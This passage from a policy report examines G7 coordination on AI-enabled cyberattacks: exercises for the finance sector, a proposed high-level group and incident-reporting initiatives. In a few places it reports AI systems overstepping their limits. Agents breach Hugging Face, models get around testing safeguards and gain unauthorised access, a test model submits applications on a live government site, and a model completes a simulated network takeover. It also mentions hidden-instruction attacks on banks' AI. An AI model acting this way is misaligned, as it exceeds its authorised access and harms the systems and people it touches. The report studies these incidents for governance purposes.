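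General accusations are easier to agree on. In the Evian text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) published, the leaders repeated the need to "jointly address North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and cybercrimes". The foreign ministers followed in November with a promise to cooperate on North Korean attacks. Such statements keep up political pressure but do not establish who broke into a particular bank.

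To impose sanctions, each member must make a further decision under its own law. The US Treasury can freeze a hacker's American assets without foreign approval, but the EU needs the agreement of all 27 member states, 24 of which have no seat of their own at the G7. G7 ministers can compare lists of names and aim to impose sanctions on the same date. In November they reaffirmed their close coordination on sanctions against Russia, but that commitment concerned the war in Ukraine.

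Slow agreement on who is to blame for an attack does the most harm when it delays protective advice. A pharmacy chain can fix a software flaw without knowing whether a spy or a thief is exploiting it. The G7 could avoid much of the problem by letting technical warnings go out before its members agree on who is responsible.

#### The attacks on Italy's foreign minister

Sensitive data belonging to Antonio Tajani and his family appeared on the dark web, according to Abendzeitung's *G7 soll sich mit Hackerangriffen befassen* (2026). Tajani made the attacks public and wanted to put them on the G7's agenda. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni believes pro-Russian forces were responsible.

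Nothing public indicates that AI was involved or that Italian officials suspected it was. The suspicion was about who the hackers were, and "pro-Russian" could describe people who worked for the Russian state or who only sympathised with it. The difference matters if Italy wants its partners to go beyond discussion, because sanctions require a named person or organisation and enough evidence to survive a court challenge.

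In their passage on Ukraine, the G7 Foreign Ministers referred to Russia's "malicious hybrid activities against Ukraine and other partners". The phrase is broad enough to cover hacking, but it doesn't assign responsibility for the attacks on Tajani. Haberler reported that the ministers separately warned about criminals using AI, but that warning doesn't connect AI to Tajani's case.

### The decision in Bangkok

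The most concrete G7 step of October 2026 came from the finance ministers and central bank governors, who met in Bangkok on 15 October during the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, EconoTimes reported. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) describes this as a decision taken at the meeting, based on her remarks to the press. Her announcement is the main public evidence that the ministers made such a decision.

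The exercises focus on finance, as ntv's *G7-Staaten wollen Abwehr von KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen testen* (2026) also noted. Participants will work through simulated incidents that affect financial institutions and critical payment services, paying particular attention to attackers who use advanced AI. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the exercises are meant to test whether public authorities can detect a threat in time, exchange information and coordinate their response. An official at Japan's finance ministry said the results would help assess existing security protocols and update the instructions for responding to new threats.

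Finance ministries and central banks are to take part. The organisers are also considering whether to include private banks and other financial companies, depending on the scenario. It would be odd to leave them out of an exercise on payments, since they run most of the systems and would notice an attack first. Commercial banks would also have a better idea than a central bank of how long they would take to restore their accounts. However, officials may speak more freely about their own weaknesses when the companies they supervise aren't listening, which is a reason to exclude those companies, at least from some sessions.

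The organisers had not published dates, a duration or a list of scenarios. Without a date, the plan could easily slip into 2027, when the United States holds the G7 presidency. A delay might do little harm, because the US Treasury has already said it wants more practical cooperation through the Cyber Expert Group. Meanwhile, some financial regulators are working on the same threat alone. Colliander reports that Sweden's regulator has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves.

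### What the earlier exercises left on record

The Banque de France organised the G7's first cross-border financial cyber exercise in June 2019. According to Thomas (2019), it was to last three days and involve 24 financial authorities from the seven countries, with private participants from France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In the scenario, malware had infected a technical component that much of the financial sector used. This scenario remains a good choice for rehearsing the response to an AI-enabled attack, because an attacker who uses a model to find one flaw in shared software can get into many banks.

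A month before the exercise, Villeroy de Galhau (2019), then head of the Banque de France, wrote in *Cybersecurity* that it would test whether the authorities could exchange information and take collective decisions using a communication protocol designed for the purpose. He warned that it would reach its full potential "only if all lessons are properly drawn", and promised a set of guiding principles afterwards.

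Those principles appeared in *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020). They are sensible guidance on how to plan and assess an exercise, but they don't show how the 24 authorities performed, such as how long the first message took or whether two central banks gave different advice.

A later exercise, apparently in 2021, included finance ministers and central bank chiefs, according to BloombergQuint's *G-7 Runs Cyber-Security Exercise as Financial Threats Climb*. Another, on 17 April 2024, mainly aimed to improve how the authorities communicate and coordinate their responses, according to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024). The Banque de France says 23 financial authorities took part, along with participants from private industry.

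The most recent exercise took place on 18 May 2026. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026) reports that it tested "key improvements" that officials had identified through earlier simulations and workshops. So the earlier rounds exposed weaknesses that the participants tried to correct, but the public doesn't know what those weaknesses were. The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often.

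| Exercise | Public participants | Private participants | Scenario | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 24 financial authorities | From France, Germany, Italy and Japan | Malware in a widely used technical component | General guidance on exercises, in 2020 |
| April 2024 | 23 financial authorities | Yes | Large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in all G7 jurisdictions | The exercise's aims and format |
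| May 2026 | Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities | None named | Large attack across all G7 jurisdictions | A mention of improvements, without details |
| Announced in October 2026 | Finance ministries and central banks | Possible, depending on the scenario | Attackers using advanced AI; details not public | No date yet |

The press release for the May 2026 exercise doesn't mention AI in the scenario, although Anthropic had started Project Glasswing the month before. Planning may simply have begun before the project did. The omission explains why finance ministers would want another exercise so soon.

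The new exercises can draw on a statement about AI that the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued in September 2025. The group asked financial institutions whether their response plans covered both "AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents", though it set no guidance or regulatory expectations. In an AI-enhanced attack, the attacker uses AI against a bank. AI-specific incidents include cases where the bank's own AI system leaks data or follows an attacker's hidden instructions. A bank might be well prepared for one kind but have no plan for the other.

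The statement also warned that a serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions at once, depending on how easily they could replace the service. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models made that concern more concrete. In an exercise, the provider could switch off its model on the second day, partly to stop the attacker, and the banks could then report which of their own defences had stopped working.

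The finance track's experience doesn't necessarily apply to hospitals or power stations, for which the EU's exercises are a better comparison. Cyber Europe 2026, held on 10 and 11 June, involved around 5,000 experts, including representatives from the UK, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026). Its scenario combined attacks on ports and railways with ransomware at transport authorities. Participants had to coordinate at technical, operational and political levels, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). A G7 exercise on that scale would be expensive, but even a small one bringing together finance officials and a few cyber agencies and health ministries would test something new.

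### What an exercise would have to measure

The G7 guide defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and participants talk through their roles, without deploying any equipment. This is useful for discovering that two ministries both think they are in charge, but it doesn't show well how quickly a warning would reach people, because everyone who needs it is already in the room.

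The G7 would need to run what the guide calls a communication and logistics exercise to find out how long a warning takes in practice. This exercise checks whether the phone numbers work, whether officials can reach the right people and who stands in for someone on leave. Organisers could run it unannounced on a Saturday night for very little money. The finance track could agree on the procedure in its tabletop sessions and test it this way a few months later.

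Most of the failures described above would show up in a handful of measurements:

| Measurement | What a poor result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Time to first warning, from the moment one authority recognises a cross-border attack until the last G7 member has a message it can act on | Missing contacts, or slow approval by the sender |
| Further time until banks or hospitals in each country can see the advice | Confidentiality labels that are too strict |
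| Number of contradictory instructions that the same company receives | No shared wording, or no call before publication |
| Time until the AI provider closes the right accounts and preserves its records | No contact at the provider, or no agreement on when to act |
| Time until the most exposed systems have a fix, and the share of updated systems that then fail | Patching that is too slow or too hurried |
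| Hours that protective advice waits for a decision on blame | Technical and political approval tied together |

The time to first warning should run until the last member receives the message. An average would look respectable even if five members heard within an hour and Japan heard after a week, which is roughly what went wrong for the clinic in Osaka. Similarly, the measurement on patches needs both halves, because a team that knows it will be judged only on speed will install everything at once.

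In a simulation, some of these numbers would be estimates, and participants could make them look better than they are. The guide warns organisers not to encourage people to "play to pass", and suggests that organisers who notice a gap during planning leave it for participants to discover. For example, an organiser who circulates a new contact list the day before would learn very little about whether the old one worked. The guide also says assessors should check whether participants knew what the others were doing and why. This would be the quickest way to catch conflicting advice before it reached a bank.

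The guide recommends writing a report after each exercise that links each weakness to a corrective action, with someone responsible and a target date. The G7 has good reason to keep most of this report confidential, since a list of its weak points would help attackers. But it could publish the time to first warning from each exercise without revealing much, so outsiders could see whether it was falling.

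## Organising the follow-up: a high-level group or a new body

France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026, and by early December no one had publicly taken responsibility for turning the October discussion into working arrangements. The G7 could create the high-level group that France mentioned, leave the work with the four existing groups, or give it to a new body. Governments and companies proposed several new bodies during 2026. Most would test models or set standards, so even a successful one might not get a warning to the clinic in Osaka any sooner.

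### What a high-level group would do

The group would coordinate the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign tracks both routinely and in emergencies, so it would need two kinds of meeting. In quiet periods, senior officials could meet a few times a year to check that each track knew what the others were doing. During an attack, they would have to talk within hours. 春夏冬 reports no timetable for either, and no members, mandate, staff or starting date for the group.

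Suppose attackers use an AI model against payment systems in Italy and Japan on the same night. The cyber agencies want to publish a warning immediately. The finance ministries want a few hours to prepare, because worried customers may rush to withdraw their money. The foreign ministries suspect a particular state and don't want the warning to hint at it. Each existing group brings together only one kind of official, so none can settle the disagreement. A high-level group could settle it in one call, provided its members had the authority to overrule a ministry.

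Each G7 leader already has a personal representative, known as a sherpa, who negotiates the summit texts and resolves disputes between tracks. Sherpas could also take on AI incidents, which would avoid the need for a new group, but they cover subjects as varied as Ukraine and cancer and mostly work to the summit calendar. National security officials who already run crisis meetings at home would probably do the job better.

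Joining the group would also force each government to get organised. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle in advance how its ministries would work together if it wanted to take part from the beginning. The same is true of the United States. In the Turin example, two American offices each had part of the information and neither knew about the other's. An American official who expected questions from seven partners would have had a good reason to ask both offices, although a G7 group could not have fixed the problem from outside.

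### Existing groups or another layer

Using the existing groups would be quicker than creating a new body. Their members already know one another, and the United States takes part in all four. The finance group has rehearsed cross-border attacks. A new body would first need agreement on its membership, funding and handling of secrets, which could easily take a year.

The existing groups' record is less encouraging outside finance. The two products that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) commended in its Paris declaration are guidance documents, and neither helps an official who has to warn six other governments urgently, outside working hours. The agencies could write an alert procedure without a new group above them. They have not published one, perhaps because they rely on private arrangements or because nobody senior has asked for one.

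A high-level group could make requests, but it would have no analysts, no emergency desk and no power over companies. The worst outcome would be for the group to insist on approving warnings before agencies sent them. If the seven countries and the EU each took two hours to clear a text in turn, the warning would go out 16 hours late. Agencies should therefore keep sending alerts directly to one another, with the group copied in. Its members would meet when the tracks disagreed or when a decision was beyond an agency's authority, such as permission to pass classified information to Japan.

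The G7 already has a light arrangement of this kind, the Rapid Response Mechanism against foreign interference in democracies, which its leaders set up at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Each member has a contact point, and Canada's foreign ministry runs a permanent coordination unit whichever country holds the presidency. The mechanism needed no treaty or headquarters. Its public output has been mostly analysis and joint statements, though, and a disinformation campaign usually leaves more time to react than a break-in does. The permanent unit would be the most useful part to copy for AI incidents. A few staff on loan from one member could keep the contact list up to date and organise tests.

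Coordination can't help with incidents that governments never hear about. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that developers report incidents or that independent experts investigate them. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation. A high-level group could at least ask any member that received such a report to share the findings. It couldn't order an investigation unless the members gave it that power, which seems very unlikely.

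### The alternatives to a G7 group

The table compares the high-level group with three proposals that governments or companies made between June and September 2026.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Role in reporting incidents | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 high-level group | Presumably senior officials from the G7 countries and the EU | None so far | Coordination between tracks | Took part in the October discussion; no separate position on record |
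| Canada's "technology stability board" | Still open; Canada approached G7 counterparts | Evaluation of models before release; no enforcement powers on record | None on record | None on record |
| US-led coalition | Still open; Canada was in favour | Influence over international rules and standards | None on record | Would lead, but made no binding commitment |
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September | None; signatories want UN members to explore a new institution | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Not a signatory on 21 September |

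#### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, Karadeglija reported. The board would evaluate AI models before their release. Solomon had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

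The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from about two dozen economies, with a small secretariat in Basel. Its members agree on standards, apply them through their own laws and review one another's progress, but the board itself can't pass laws or fine banks. The G7 created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999, and the G20 replaced the forum with the present board in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. A modest G7 group can therefore grow into something larger, although in this case it took ten years.

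In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format that financial firms can use to report cyberattacks and other operational failures to different authorities. The reports go to those authorities, not to the board. An AI board could publish a similar format for developers, so that Anthropic, for example, would not have to describe one attack in five different ways. This would be useful, but it wouldn't replace phone calls on the first night of an attack.

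China and Russia are members of the Financial Stability Board. Similarly broad membership would help a body that sets AI standards, since Chinese developers make several of the best open-weight models. But no G7 cyber agency would want to tell a body that includes China and Russia about an unpatched flaw. It is unclear from Solomon's reported remarks whether Canada wants to copy the board's membership or only the general idea.

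The comparison with banking is weak on enforcement, because a supervisor that objects to what it finds can use a bank's need for a licence to make it change its practices, while AI developers generally need no licence to release a model. If the board judged a new American model too dangerous, it would have to persuade either the developer or the US government, which would have the final say in practice.

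#### The US-led coalition

At the leaders' working lunch in Evian on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC, and reports that Canada was in favour. Sam Altman of OpenAI instead suggested an international forum for testing models. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

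The best argument for a US-led coalition is that the US government hears first from most frontier developers, and none of the other bodies would work well without it. Leading the coalition would give the US government more reason to share what it knew, because sharing would be part of the role it had asked the other members to give it.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed at the lunch that the US government take the lead, which was awkward because five days earlier that government had barred all foreigners from the company's two newest models. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) describes a tension between the companies' call for global rules and the growing influence of US strategic interests over those rules. The companies also had a stake in the outcome, since they would have to follow whatever standards the coalition wrote. Before accepting American leadership,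 the other members could reasonably ask the US government to promise advance notice the next time it restricted a model.

The proposal concerned rules and standards, and Constantin does not mention incidents. A coalition could add an alert system later, but if the aim is rapid warnings, asking Washington for them directly would be simpler.

#### The September call

Norway and Finland began the proposal with the widest support, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call lists signatories from 20 countries, including Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. From the G7, only Canada, Germany and the Commission were on the list on 21 September, when it was still open to others.

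The signatories want governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and more transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". This is closer than the other proposals to what the G7 discussed on reporting a month later, and just as vague, with no definition of "serious", no recipient and no deadline. The signatories mention AI systems that get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real systems, so they clearly had cases like Hugging Face in mind. It is less clear whether a criminal's deliberate use of a model would count as a "safety incident".

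They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of ability. This would be valuable because states could meet before anyone suffered an attack. For example, the institution might have convened them in the spring, when Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. But governments would need to agree on the thresholds and keep revising them as models improved. They would also need developers to share test results, which is hard to arrange while the United States stays outside.

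Broad membership would help warnings reach countries outside the G7, which attackers also target. A hospital in Kenya deserves a warning too. But agencies share less when they don't know who will read the message. A small group could meet both needs by exchanging the sensitive details first and then sending the wider membership advice that is safe to publish.

Canada supported all three proposals. This may mean that they can coexist, or only that Canada would accept almost any body the United States might join.

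### From the Tokyo talks to the Paris Call

France and Japan reached no new agreement in their Tokyo talks on 5 November. They plan to hold the next round in 2027, but it could be delayed. According to 日本時事新聞, they had intended to hold the November round in 2025.

France made more visible progress outside the G7 four days later, on 9 November, when Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced the meeting as part of the Global Tech Thinkers initiative. Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the countries as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

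Macron named better sharing of alerts after serious incidents as one of the meeting's three priorities. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds some urgency by referring to "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting and other areas, but the signatories set no deadline for an alert. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes the text as a diplomatic statement, so it creates no legal duty for the companies or the governments. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the text lacks enforcement power.

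The ten companies that signed include at least one from every G7 country, such as Sakana AI from Japan, Domyn from Italy and Synthesia from Britain. They also include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the July incident. But only two G7 governments signed, France and Canada. Synthesia, for example, has promised to help share alerts about serious incidents under a text that the British government has not signed.

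US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or China. Google's absence matters most for early warnings involving closed models, because it runs some of the most capable ones and can see how customers use them. Meta and the Chinese developers matter more for open-weight models. Others can still sign, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

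The Paris text repeats, almost word for word, the sentence about "inherently global" risks that France had attributed only to its own presidency in October. The US decision not to sign makes it slightly more likely that Washington had been uncomfortable with that sentence, although it may have objected to something else or just not wanted to join.

The Paris Call also resembles the platform that Macron announced at Evian. France may have moved the work outside the G7 because a voluntary text doesn't need all seven members. That move gained developers' signatures but left out most G7 governments. A G7 high-level group would include all seven governments, but no company would be required to give it information.

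The digital ministers did not announce another meeting to take up the option. As of mid-November, 日本時事新聞 counted two G7 digital ministers' meetings in 2026, in May and October. There was no public sign of a third by early December.

### The handover to the United States

Under the usual rotation, the United States would chair the G7 in 2027, as it did in 2020 after France's previous turn. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described how Canada would pass the presidency of the Cybersecurity Working Group to France for 2026, and by the same practice the group would next have an American chair. Germany and Italy began that group's AI component list under Canada's presidency and finished it under France's, which shows that work can continue through a handover when particular governments are responsible for it, but no government has yet taken on that role for the high-level group.

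The US government has become much more interested in incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what happened after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, three US agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

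Reporting "immediately" is faster than any time limit in the European or Californian rules for developers. If the process works, Washington will often learn of an AI-enabled attack days before anyone else in the G7, but it would not necessarily tell the others. Putting a defence official in charge may make sharing harder, because reports could end up in systems for classified information, and an agency would then have to prepare a version without the classified details before warning a bank in Milan. Michael's team could best deal with this while it is still designing the process, by requiring the shareable part of each report to be written separately from the start.

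The Trump administration has generally opposed heavy regulation of AI, and it would quickly oppose a board that judged American models before release. A high-level group for exchanging warnings has a better chance, since governments can share information about an attack without imposing new rules on AI companies. The other G7 members would be wise to present the group to Washington as a security measure and avoid arguing about regulation.

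Other forums could continue part of the work if the United States lost interest. The UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Japan will host the Hiroshima process's Friends Group in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February. Both groups are reasonable places to discuss standards or a common reporting form, but too large for sharing details of an ongoing attack.

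### Signs that a group is working

A published mandate would be the easiest sign to check. It should specify who can call an emergency meeting, how quickly members have to join and which decisions they can take. It should also make clear that cyber agencies don't need the group's permission to send a warning. A mandate only to "promote coordination" would change very little.

Without publishing phone numbers, the members could confirm that all seven countries and the EU had each named an official and a deputy, and that someone checks the list every few months. It would be a good sign if the main AI developers had named contacts too. Without a contact at Google, for example, the group would still lose hours when it needed an account closed there.

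The first unannounced test should probably take place in January, because contact lists are most likely to be out of date just after a change of chair. It should begin with a report from a hospital or an AI developer, since the finance officials have already practised with banks. To pass, every member would have to confirm that it had received the alert and name the office that would act on it.

A real incident would be stronger evidence than any test, for example if health and finance authorities in several countries gave consistent advice on the same day. Much of the group's work would be confidential, so outsiders might never learn of its part in the response and would find it hard to tell whether it was active. The members should therefore publish the group's mandate and the date of its latest test. If neither has appeared by the time the digital ministers next meet, the four existing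 groups are probably still managing on their own.
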